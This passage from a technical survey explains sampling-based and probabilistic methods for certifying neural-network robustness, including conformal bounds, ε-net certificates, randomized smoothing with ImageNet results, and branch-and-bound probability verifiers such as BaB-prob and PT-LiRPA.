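These ranges form a box, and a box in millions of dimensions is usually much bigger than the set of outputs it contains. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues) gets tighter limits by training a small network to imitate the large one. NNV computes a set that contains the small network's outputs for every input in the region, and conformal inference bounds the difference between the two networks. If the imitation is poor, the limits are wider but the guarantee still holds. A later version, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), replaces the small network with the region spanned by sampled outputs and bounds how far new outputs fall outside it.

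NNV classifies a pixel as robust if the lower limit for its correct label is above the upper limits for all other labels. The certificate then guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that a random change to this image leaves the labels of all robust pixels unchanged with probability at least 1 − p. The user has to choose the distribution of changes, and NNV has to draw new samples for each image.

The later version handled networks with 5 to 15 million parameters for lung images, eye scans and street scenes. With 8,000 samples, it certified p = 0.1% at 99.7% confidence in 6 to 18 minutes on average. On a network with 66 million parameters, the simpler box method left less than 0.08% of pixels undecided, while two methods based on randomized smoothing left between 5% and 39% undecided. This comparison somewhat favors the conformal method. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers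 only random changes to the image, while smoothing covers every small change, though for a noise-averaged version of the network.

Another test checked the arithmetic on a network with 60 hidden layers, where drawing a million fresh samples was practical. At most 0.01% of outputs were supposed to fall outside the limits, and about 0.0012% did.

### One sample for many claims

A certificate for one image is little evidence of how a classifier behaves in general. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, extend the guarantee to the whole data distribution. For each sampled input, they record its robustness, meaning the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, and the score that the classifier assigns to its own answer. They call this score confidence, but it is unrelated to 1 − δ. They want to support claims of the form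 "inputs with a score of at least s are almost always robust out to distance r", for every s and r at once.

The zero-failure bound would apply only to a single pair of s and r chosen before sampling. If a user looked at the sample first and then picked the largest r that no sampled input contradicts, the bound would not apply, because with infinitely many pairs to choose from, some false claim might match the sample by chance.

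An ε-net is a finite set of points that includes at least one point from every region with probability ε or more, for some chosen family of regions. Here each input becomes a point in a plane, with robustness on one axis and score on the other. Each region contains the counterexamples to one claim, which are the points with score at least s and robustness below r. If the sample is an ε-net and a region contains no sampled point, the region's probability must be less than ε.

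The number of random samples needed to form an ε-net depends on the complexity of the regions, usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every subset, and it is 2 for these corner-shaped regions. The sample size depends only on this dimension, ε and δ, so it doesn't change with image size or the number of classes. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the method needs 989,534 samples to cover every pair, roughly 21 times the about 46,000 needed for a single claim fixed in advance.

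A claim about high-scoring inputs means little if there are hardly any, so the theorem also requires the user to set a minimum share, p_min. The method uses the sample to find scores that at least this share of inputs reach. The theorem then guarantees the following with confidence 1 − δ. For every distance r and every such score s, if no sampled input scoring at least s has robustness below r, then less than a fraction ε/p_min of all inputs scoring at least s have robustness below r. With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, this bound is 1%.

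The method needs independent samples from the data distribution and a tool that measures robustness at each one. Blohm and colleagues tried the exhaustive verifier auto_LiRPA, which proves a safe distance around each input, and PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradients to look for a nearby counterexample. PGD is faster on big networks but can miss the nearest counterexample, so a certificate based on it bounds only how often PGD would succeed. With auto_LiRPA, the method combines both kinds of verification, using proofs around the sampled points and statistics for the points in between.

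Their experiments covered 40 classifiers of digits and small photographs, the largest with 9.5 million parameters. The guarantee was consistent with unseen test images in 211 of 230 runs. With δ at 0.01, the theorem allows for two or three failures, but there were 19. Noise in the test estimates may explain some of them, and the sampling probably explains many of the others. One of the two datasets contains only 60,000 images, so the researchers had to add random noise to a limited set of images to get 989,534 samples. Five of the six failures for one network came from a single split of the data. Their theorem has a weaker version for samples from a slightly wrong distribution, but using it requires knowing how wrong the distribution is.

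### What the guarantee adds to a test score

This method is still testing rather than proof, since the tester runs the network on finitely many inputs and may never see one that fails. But the statistical guarantee covers untested inputs, which an ordinary test score does not. A network that passes 1,000 tests might still fail on one input in a million, or on one in 500. If those 1,000 inputs were drawn at random from D, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence that at most 0.46% of inputs drawn from D violate the property.

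To make that claim, the tester has to follow rules that ordinary testing often breaks. The samples must be independent draws from D, so a thousand nearly identical frames from one video do not count as a thousand samples. The network must stay fixed, and its developers must not have tuned it on the same samples. The tester must also choose the property and the number of tests before seeing results, or correct for choosing them later. PROVERO makes this correction by dividing δ, and the ε-net method makes it by drawing more samples.

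Breaking the last rule can invalidate a certificate without changing its wording. A run of 1,000 clean samples supports a limit of 0.23% at 90% confidence. For "y is at most 1.99" this limit is false, since the true rate is 0.25%, but a single run produces the false certificate only 8% of the time, within the 10% that δ allows. A developer who repeats the test with fresh samples until a run comes out clean will eventually get the certificate, after about 12 attempts on average.

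Even a valid certificate does not show where the remaining failures are. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set can contain most outputs and still miss a separate cluster of unlikely ones. This matters if the cluster contains the catastrophic outcomes, if a shift in the inputs makes it more likely, or if an attacker searches for it.

The condition on D is usually the hardest to meet in practice. *Bounding the Black Box* says the approach's main weakness is its dependence on the sampling distribution. When D is random noise around a given image, as in the PROVERO and NNV experiments, a computer can draw as many independent samples as needed, and the guarantee is about as reliable as the code that draws them. But if D is supposed to be the images a classifier will be given in use, the tester has only the data that someone collected.

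## Randomized smoothing: robustness to every small change, certified by sampling

The certificates in the previous section cover random changes to an image, but an attacker does not choose changes at random. Randomized smoothing addresses this by building a new classifier from an ordinary network. The new classifier's worst-case behaviour depends on how the original network responds to random noise. Sampling can measure that response on a network of any size, and a theorem converts the measurement into a guarantee about every small change.

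The construction works with any classifier f, known as the base network. To classify an input x, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, run f on the noisy copy, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

Lecuyer and colleagues introduced randomized smoothing as a provable defence, using inequalities from differential privacy, but the radius they could prove was smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone.

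### The theorem and its worst case

Suppose f gives its top class on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and p_A is above ½. Then g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, the radius is σ/2·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which equals σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) when p_B = 1 − p_A.

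To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input a distance r in some direction. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Let A be the set of points where f returns the top class. The original cloud has at least p_A of its probability in A, and the answer cannot change as long as the moved cloud has more than half of its probability in A. Since the shape of A is unknown, the proof must cover the worst case, which is the shape with probability p_A under the original cloud and the least probability under the moved one.

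Let s be a point's position along the direction of the move, measured from x. The density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

exp((r·s − r²/2)/σ²),

which depends only on s and grows with it. The worst A therefore takes the points with the smallest s first, until their probability under the original cloud adds up to p_A. The result is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Any other set with the same original probability has to swap some of these points for points further forward, where the moved cloud is relatively denser, so its probability under the moved cloud can only be higher. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

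The rest is one-dimensional. The half-space's boundary lies at s = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the move brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by r. The probability of the top class falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

which is above ½ exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If a two-class base network is linear, its class regions are half-spaces, so smoothing leaves its answers unchanged and R is the exact distance to the boundary. For regions of other shapes, R is smaller than the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary. Suppose we use the two-input network from the first section as a classifier that answers "zero" where y is 0 and "positive" elsewhere. The "zero" region is a wedge where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at most 0. At (−0.5, 0) with σ = 0.25, about 85% of noisy copies land in the wedge, so R is 0.26, but the smoothed classifier's answer holds out to about 0.31.

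### Certifying an answer by counting votes

For a large network, nobody can compute the probability of the top class exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often that class appears.
3. Convert the count into a lower limit p_A with the Clopper–Pearson bound, at confidence 1 − δ.
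4. If p_A is above ½, return the class and the radius R. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the verifier must fix the class before drawing the sample that tests it.

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same class and δ is 0.001. Then p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 3.81. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.9, the largest possible with 100,000 samples. This maximum grows slowly with the number of samples, from 1.6 with 10,000 to 2.2 with a million.

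If the certificate is true, g gives the same answer for every change shorter than 1.9, including one designed by an attacker who knows the network perfectly. With a correct implementation, the certificate can be false only if the noise sample was unrepresentative, which has probability at most δ.

Small departures from the procedure can invalidate the guarantee, though. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, studied systems that discard some noisy copies before the vote, such as those on which the network is unsure. If such a system discards nine copies in ten and one class wins nine tenths of the remaining votes, its vote share is 0.9, but only 0.09 of all noisy copies were both kept and given that class. The theorem applies to the second number. In one of their examples with σ = 1, using the vote share in the formula gives a radius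 of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also tested a published filter and found that the answer did change within radii computed this way. Counting discarded copies in the total fixes the error, and in the example it gives a radius of exactly 0.10. If the set of kept points is convex, the ordinary formula remains valid.

### The record on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence anyone had made work at full resolution on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 could move one value from 0 to 1 or shift 1,000 values by about 8 of 255 brightness levels each.

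The base network has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, in front of a standard classifier, without training either model. The theorem holds for any f, so they could treat the pair as the base network. They denoised each copy in a single step because repeated denoising produced sharper images with invented details that misled the classifier.

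Later work changed the denoising or the classifier. *DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy 40 times, using ten random steps per run, and takes a majority vote. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner et al., 2025) trains one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) keeps the diffusion model but retrains the classifier on the denoising errors that hurt its accuracy most.

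The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. The noise level σ is in brackets.

| Method | Noise samples per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 49% (0.25) | 37% (0.5) | 19% (1.0) | 12% (1.0) |
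| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 71.1% (0.25) | 54.3% (0.5) | 29.5% (1.0) | 13.1% (1.0) |
| *DensePure*, 2022 | 10,000 | 77.8% (0.25) | 67.0% (0.5) | 42.2% (1.0) | 25.8% (1.0) |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 100,000 | 64.0% (best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0) | 51.2% (best of 0.25, 0.5, 1.0) | 32.6% (1.0) | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 74% (0.5) | 64% (0.5) | 40% (1.0) | 29% (1.0) |

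(Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for their result at radius 2.0, but 100,000 samples at that noise level cannot certify beyond 1.9, and later papers pair the result with the accuracy of the σ = 1.0 model.)

The rows are not directly comparable. DensePure used a large classifier that is right on 88.6% of clean images. When Lei and colleagues reran it with a smaller classifier, five votes and 10,000 samples, it certified 64.6% at radius 0.5 and 38.4% at radius 1.0. Their own network of the same size certified 62.6% and 45.2%. Much of DensePure's apparent lead therefore comes from its classifier. The figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues rest on only 100 test images, so each could easily be off by four or five points.

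Diffusion denoisers still led in 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based methods and outperforms every other type except the denoisers in its ImageNet comparison.

### What smoothing costs

The most obvious drawback is that certification is slow. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics processor with 10,000 samples. Their own network took 6 seconds per image, single-step diffusion denoising took nearly 4 minutes, and DensePure took 52 minutes, even with five votes instead of 40.

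Researchers have tried to reduce the computation that certification requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. Any such method must still supply a true lower limit on p_A for the theorem to apply. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that need less computation but have only a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over inputs rather than for each input.

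Critics also object to the sampling error. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method without randomness, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take far more samples. The claim about samples is too strong. With 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, cutting this chance, δ, from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the samples restores it. But no number of samples brings δ to zero, so smoothing cannot provide certainty.

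A certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. At (−0.15, 0) the two-input network's output is 0, so the original classifier returns "zero". With σ = 0.25, only 44% of noisy copies of this input get that label, so the smoothed classifier returns "positive". Using the guarantee in practice requires deploying the smoothed classifier and running the network many times for every input.

Predictions need fewer runs than certificates do. Cohen and colleagues made each ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies of the image. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close to rule out a wrong answer with 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

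An attacker can make abstentions more common. Within the certified radius, the top class may keep barely more than half of the probability, and a small sample cannot detect such a narrow lead. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the lead stays clear. In the unanimous example, the top class keeps at least 60% of the probability out to a distance of 1.78, which is only slightly less than the full certified radius.

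Noise also destroys information. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is right on 88.6% of clean images without smoothing. Smoothing reduced this to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. Less noise preserves more accuracy but limits the radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.25, they certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 1.0. At σ = 1.0, they certified only 50.0% at radius 0.5 but 42.0% at 1.0. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that increasing DensePure's votes from one to five raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images.

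In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) address the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each input. This is valid only if σ stays the same throughout the certified ball, since otherwise an attacker could change the noise level along with the image. They therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, and certify its choice in the same way. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add up. On ImageNet they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Prediction takes about 60% more computation.

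### Changes measured pixel by pixel

Smoothing gives much weaker guarantees when the attacker may change every pixel a little, which is the kind of change most exhaustive verifiers consider. If an image has d values and each changes by e, the Euclidean length of the change is e√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so √d is 388. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness to a change of 0.0013 in every value, about a third of one brightness level out of 255. To cover 8 levels, the radius would have to be 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation of σ = 3.2, about three times the range from black to white.

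One might hope that a different kind of noise would do better. In 2020 three papers showed that this hope is mostly vain:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered a large family of noise distributions that treat all coordinates alike and independently. The largest per-pixel change they can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
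- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution that works for every base network. To certify a change of e in every pixel, the average squared noise must grow in proportion to d·e² for 99% of pixels, until it drowns the image.
- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reached the same 1/√d limit for every method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise.

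*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) overstates the problem when it concludes that even the Euclidean radius diminishes as d grows. It cites a bound under which this radius is less than 5/√d times a second factor, but that factor is roughly the typical length of the noise, which is σ√d for Gaussian noise. The bound is therefore about 5σ for any large d and does not shrink at a fixed σ.

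Cohen and colleagues argued that larger versions of the same picture tolerate more noise. If the width and height double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the Euclidean radius can both double. But √d also doubles, so the per-pixel radius stays the same, at a fraction of a brightness level.

A more promising way round the limits is to drop the assumption that the verifier measures only how often each class wins under one kind of noise. The half-space is the worst case only because the verifier has no other information about f, and real networks are rarely half-spaces. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) separates the noise that defines the classifier from the noise used to gather information about it, so extra measurements can rule out the worst shapes. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) points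 to two other proposals, double sampling and reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing, but notes that researchers have worked far more on proving the limits than on overcoming them.

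## Proving bounds on the probability of failure

Random testing and smoothing both rely on samples, which can be misleading. Another approach also quantifies how often a property fails, but does so by analysing the whole input region. It gives lower and upper bounds on the failure probability that do not depend on random sampling.

The approach is most attractive for very rare failures, which random testing can rule out only with billions of clean runs. Suppose the inputs vary by Gaussian noise, and bound propagation gives a linear function that the output never exceeds on a region containing nearly all of the noise. If the average of that function lies six of its standard deviations below the safety limit, the failure probability is at most Φ(−6), or about one in a billion, plus the probability that the noise falls outside the region, where the verifier must count every input as a possible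 failure. This bound requires no test runs.

### Measuring the safe part of the square

In the two-input network, the property "y is at most 1.5" does not hold for every point in the square. The linear bounds from exhaustive verification can show how often it holds for points drawn uniformly at random.

Linear relaxation gave y ≤ x1 + 2, so y is at most 1.5 wherever x1 is at most −0.5, a quarter of the square. The lower limit is y ≥ 2·x1, so the property certainly fails where x1 is above 0.75, an eighth of the square. The safe share therefore lies between 25% and 87.5%.

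Splitting on the sign of x1 + x2 narrows this range:

- If x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is 0 and y is at most (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. This proves the property wherever x1 − x2 is at most 1, which adds 7/16 of the square.
- If x1 + x2 is positive or zero, y is at most (3·x1 + x2 + 2)/2. This proves the property wherever 3·x1 + x2 is at most 1, which adds 3/16.

The verifier has now proved 10/16 of the input region safe, or 62.5%. A second split, on the sign of x1 − x2, determines whether each of the two ReLUs is active, so y is an exact linear formula in each case and the verifier only has to measure areas.

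| Case | Value of y | Safe share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Both units off | 0 | 16/64 |
| Only h1 on | x1 + x2 | 15/64 |
| Only h2 on | x1 − x2 | 15/64 |
| Both units on | 2·x1 | 9/64 |
| Total | | 55/64, or 85.9% |

A verifier can stop earlier if the user only wants to know whether the safe share reaches some threshold. For a threshold of 60%, one split is enough to answer yes. For 90%, the answer is no before any split, because the first upper limit was 87.5%.

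### Why counting is harder than searching

Larger networks can have far too many cases to measure, and there is probably no general way around this. The section on exhaustive proof describes how to turn a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a network with exactly one counterexample for each solution of the formula. If every combination of 0s and 1s is an equally likely input, the network's failure probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so calculating it exactly also gives the number of solutions.

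The class #P contains the problems of counting how many candidates pass a quick check. Counting the solutions of 3-SAT is #P-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in #P. If the inputs lie on a finite grid, checking whether one of them violates a property takes a single run of the network, so counting violations is in #P, and it is also #P-complete. For continuous inputs the answer is a volume instead of a count, and the problem is usually called #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in #P.

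Counting the violations also shows whether any exist, so counting is at least as hard as searching. It is probably much harder. One counterexample proves that a network has a violation, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that exactly 4,217 grid points fail. Counting can be hard even when searching is easy. If each clause of the formula has two terms instead of three, finding a solution is fast, but counting the solutions is still #P-complete.

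Approximating the number of violations is also hard. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) points out that no fast deterministic algorithm can always get the count right to within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such an algorithm would have to distinguish zero violations from one. Random testing avoids this problem because it only estimates the violation rate to within a set number of percentage points, which is too coarse to distinguish one violation in a billion from none.

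### Splitting the inputs or splitting the neurons

PROVEN (Weng et al., 2019) does only the first step of the worked example. It computes linear bounds once and converts them into limits on the probability. With Gaussian noise, this takes one evaluation of Φ for each limit. The method is fast and sound but incomplete, so in the example it would stop after showing that the probability is between 25% and 87.5%.

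PV, a verifier by Boetius, Leue and Sutter, splits the input region into boxes. If the inputs vary independently, the probability of a box is just the product of one-dimensional probabilities. The drawback is the number of boxes. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, but more than 10⁹⁰⁰ for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the signs of the neurons instead, as the worked example did. Their verifier decides whether a property holds with at least a chosen probability:

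1. Compute linear limits on the output and on the input to every ReLU, and turn them into a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the property holds.
2. Add up the lower limits of all the cases so far, and do the same for the upper limits. If the lower total reaches the threshold, return "true". If the upper total is below it, return "false".
3. Otherwise, take the case with the widest gap between its limits and split it on the sign of an undecided ReLU.
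4. Recompute the limits for the two new cases and go back to step 2.

The condition for a ReLU to be on is linear in the network's inputs in the first layer but not in deeper layers, where BaB-prob uses two linear conditions instead. The stricter condition holds only where the ReLU is certainly on and gives the lower bound, while the looser one holds wherever the ReLU might be on and gives the upper bound. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the two bounds are equal. Because there are finitely many ReLUs, the method is complete if it can calculate the probabilities exactly.

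BaB-prob has two versions. The first splits ReLUs layer by layer, which keeps the conditions exact, and does best on most fully connected networks. The second splits the ReLU that seems likely to tighten the bounds most, unless the linear bounds leave the sign of its input unclear with a probability above 1%. On convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, the second version needs up to a hundred times fewer splits than the first.

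Wang and Tsiotras added Gaussian noise to inputs and asked whether the required property held with probability at least 95%. Each tool had 120 seconds per problem. The table shows the share of problems each tool settled. For BaB-prob, it shows the result of the better version.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers (SafeNLP) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
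| Digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Photographs, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Splitting the inputs works clearly better on ACAS Xu, while splitting the neurons is better for all the problems with more inputs. An older method based on semidefinite programming ran out of time or memory on every problem it could take as input, except for some toy networks. The image tests were easier than ordinary robustness tests because each covered only one wrong label, chosen at random.

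*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (April 2026) also uses boxes but chooses the cuts more carefully. It runs the network on random points, favours those whose outputs lie close to the safety limit, and fits a regression tree to them, which divides the region into boxes by cutting on one input at a time. CROWN then tries to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the method cuts the most probable undecided box again. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so the proven bounds hold even if a bad sample slows the method down.

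On nine ACAS Xu networks, this method took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes and left 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points undecided. ProbStar, an earlier tool that works only for ReLU networks, left 4.6 to 12 points undecided. A basic version of the method behind PV ran out of time on all nine, even with two hours for each. PV's 92% in the table is for an easier task, in which it only had to settle a 95% threshold. On these nine networks, the programs had to keep cutting until no undecided box had a probability above 0.001%.

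These bounds are still loose by the standards of random testing. The tightest show that one network is safe on between 98.5% and 100% of inputs, which means a failure rate of at most 1.5%. By comparison, 4,600 random runs without a failure would support a bound of 0.1% at 99% confidence. The bounds also get looser as the number of input variables grows. On rocket-landing networks with nine input variables and only 100 hidden units, the hull method left a gap of 8 to 65 percentage points between the lower and upper bounds.

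### When an exact method falls back on sampling

BaB-prob has fewer cases, but their probabilities are harder to calculate. A case with 50 sign conditions is an irregular region with 50 or more faces, and calculating its probability under Gaussian noise can be slow. So in their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. The method is sound and complete in theory, but the program that produced the success rates gives a high-probability guarantee, with a chance δ of being wrong.

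They bound that chance with Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can stray. If the estimated lower limit clears the threshold by a margin t, the chance of error is at most

exp(−N·t²/(2V + 2t/3)),

where N is the number of samples per probability and V adds up q(1 − q) over all the cases, q being the lower limit for each case. By this formula, more than 99.5% of the settled problems reached a confidence of 99.99%.

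However, the formula assumes a fixed list of cases. In practice, BaB-prob uses the estimates to decide which case to split next and when to stop. If the confidence is still below 99.99%, it continues until the formula gives a high enough figure or time runs out. This is a milder form of repeating a test until it passes. Dividing δ among all the rounds would fix the problem and require only a slightly larger N, because the error shrinks exponentially with N.

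A more basic objection is that sampling removes the reason for doing the analysis. To certify a 95% threshold with 99.99% confidence, a tester needs only about 180 runs of the network without a failure. BaB-prob draws 100,000 samples for every probability and gives the same kind of guarantee. For high-dimensional inputs, the results show that the search over cases works, but not that it is better than simple testing. The analysis would regain its advantage if someone could calculate the probabilities exactly, as is already practical for boxes.

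### Sampling inside the proof

PT-LiRPA uses samples at an earlier stage. Like exhaustive methods, it checks whether a property holds for every input in a region, but it accepts a small chance of a wrong answer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) addresses a weakness of linear relaxation. The upper line for a ReLU depends on the limits l and u of its input, and in deep networks those limits are usually much too wide. PT-LiRPA runs up to 350,000 random points through the network and takes l and u from the lowest and highest values observed at each ReLU.

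An observed range is never wider than the true one, so a line based on it may be too low somewhere. In the two-input network, x1 + x2 ranges from −2 to 2, but 10,000 random points would typically reach only about ±1.975. The upper line for h1 then becomes (x1 + x2 + 1.975)/2, which is 1.9875 at the corner (1, 1), where h1 is 2. The bound on y still holds, because x1 + 1.975 is 2.975 at that corner and y is only 2. Slack like this often keeps the final bound valid despite such errors, but this is not guaranteed.

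In tests on ten images per network, PT-LiRPA certified average radii up to 3.31 times those of PROVEN and 3.62 times those of CROWN, at a stated confidence of at least 99%. When added to α,β-CROWN, it settled all 24 problems on a set of small photographs, while α,β-CROWN alone settled 18 and took more than three times as long.

It is doubtful that the 99% holds for the whole proof. One of the paper's theorems assumes only that the samples are independent, but it guarantees the linear bound on just a chosen fraction of the region, such as 99.9%, and an attacker could look for a counterexample in the rest. Another theorem widens each range to cover every input, using a correction based on the gaps between the most extreme samples. The correction relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values behave as the sample size approaches infinity.

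For images, 350,000 samples may be far from that limit. Suppose a unit adds up 784 pixel changes, each between −ε and ε. Its true maximum is 784ε, but random changes mostly cancel, so the highest of 350,000 samples will be around 75ε.

The allowed error must also be divided among all the units. If each end of each range is wrong with probability at most p, the confidence for m units is 1 − 2mp. For 2,048 units, 99% confidence requires a p of about 0.0000024. The experiment that measured the corrections used p = 0.01, and the corrections averaged 9% of the lowest observed value on a digit network of this size. By the theorem's formula, the required p makes each correction at least 4,000 times larger, which would leave ranges too wide to be useful. Marzari and colleagues state that their later experiments met the 99% requirement, but the tight bounds they report are hard to reconcile with corrections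 of that size.

Branch and bound weakens the figure further because PT-LiRPA estimates new ranges for every case, while 1 − 2mp accounts for only one set. An allowed error of 1% per case could add up to 100% after 100 cases.

The certificates may still be right most of the time. Marzari and colleagues compared PT-LiRPA with an exact solver on one digit network, and PT-LiRPA's limits contained the true range of all ten outputs. This is evidence that PT-LiRPA is a good heuristic, but the theorems as applied can't give users a dependable 99%.

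### Finding regions that are probably safe

Knowing where a network fails can be more useful than knowing how often, because engineers can retrain it on the bad regions or keep the system out of them. ε-ProVe, the tool in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, draws 3,500 random points from a box of inputs. It labels the box safe if all the points are safe, and unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the process on each half.

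It guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of the volume of each "safe" box is unsafe. This is the zero-failure bound from random testing, applied to many boxes at once. The theorem divides the allowed error among only the boxes that the tool returns, although a mistake could occur in any box it examines. With 3,500 samples per box, the difference hardly matters, because a box that is more than 0.5% unsafe passes with a probability of at most 1 in 42 million. The 99.9% confidence therefore holds for up to about 41,000 examined boxes. The guarantee assumes only that the sample points are drawn independently and uniformly.

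On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe found 2,462 safe boxes covering 97.5% of the region in 27 seconds. Sampling a million random points took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 99.3% safe, but did not show which parts of the region are safe. On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to identify 78.5% of the region as safe, while an exact count took nearly four hours and gave 79.1%.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) look for fewer, larger boxes in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, because thousands of small ones are hard to interpret. Their tool, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on random inputs labelled by the network and selects the boxes in which every training point has the desired output. It then tests each box on n = ln δ/ln R new points, where R is the share of the box that must have that output.

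This guarantee is weaker in two ways. The formula for n covers a single box, so a guarantee for all the boxes together requires dividing δ by the number of boxes tested. RF-ProVe also skips the fresh points when a box already contains n training points. But it selected the box because those points were all good, so they can't serve as an independent test. Drawing new points every time would fix this and take only a few thousand runs per box.

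### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods so far don't interpret the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out what algorithm a network has learned. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of K numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

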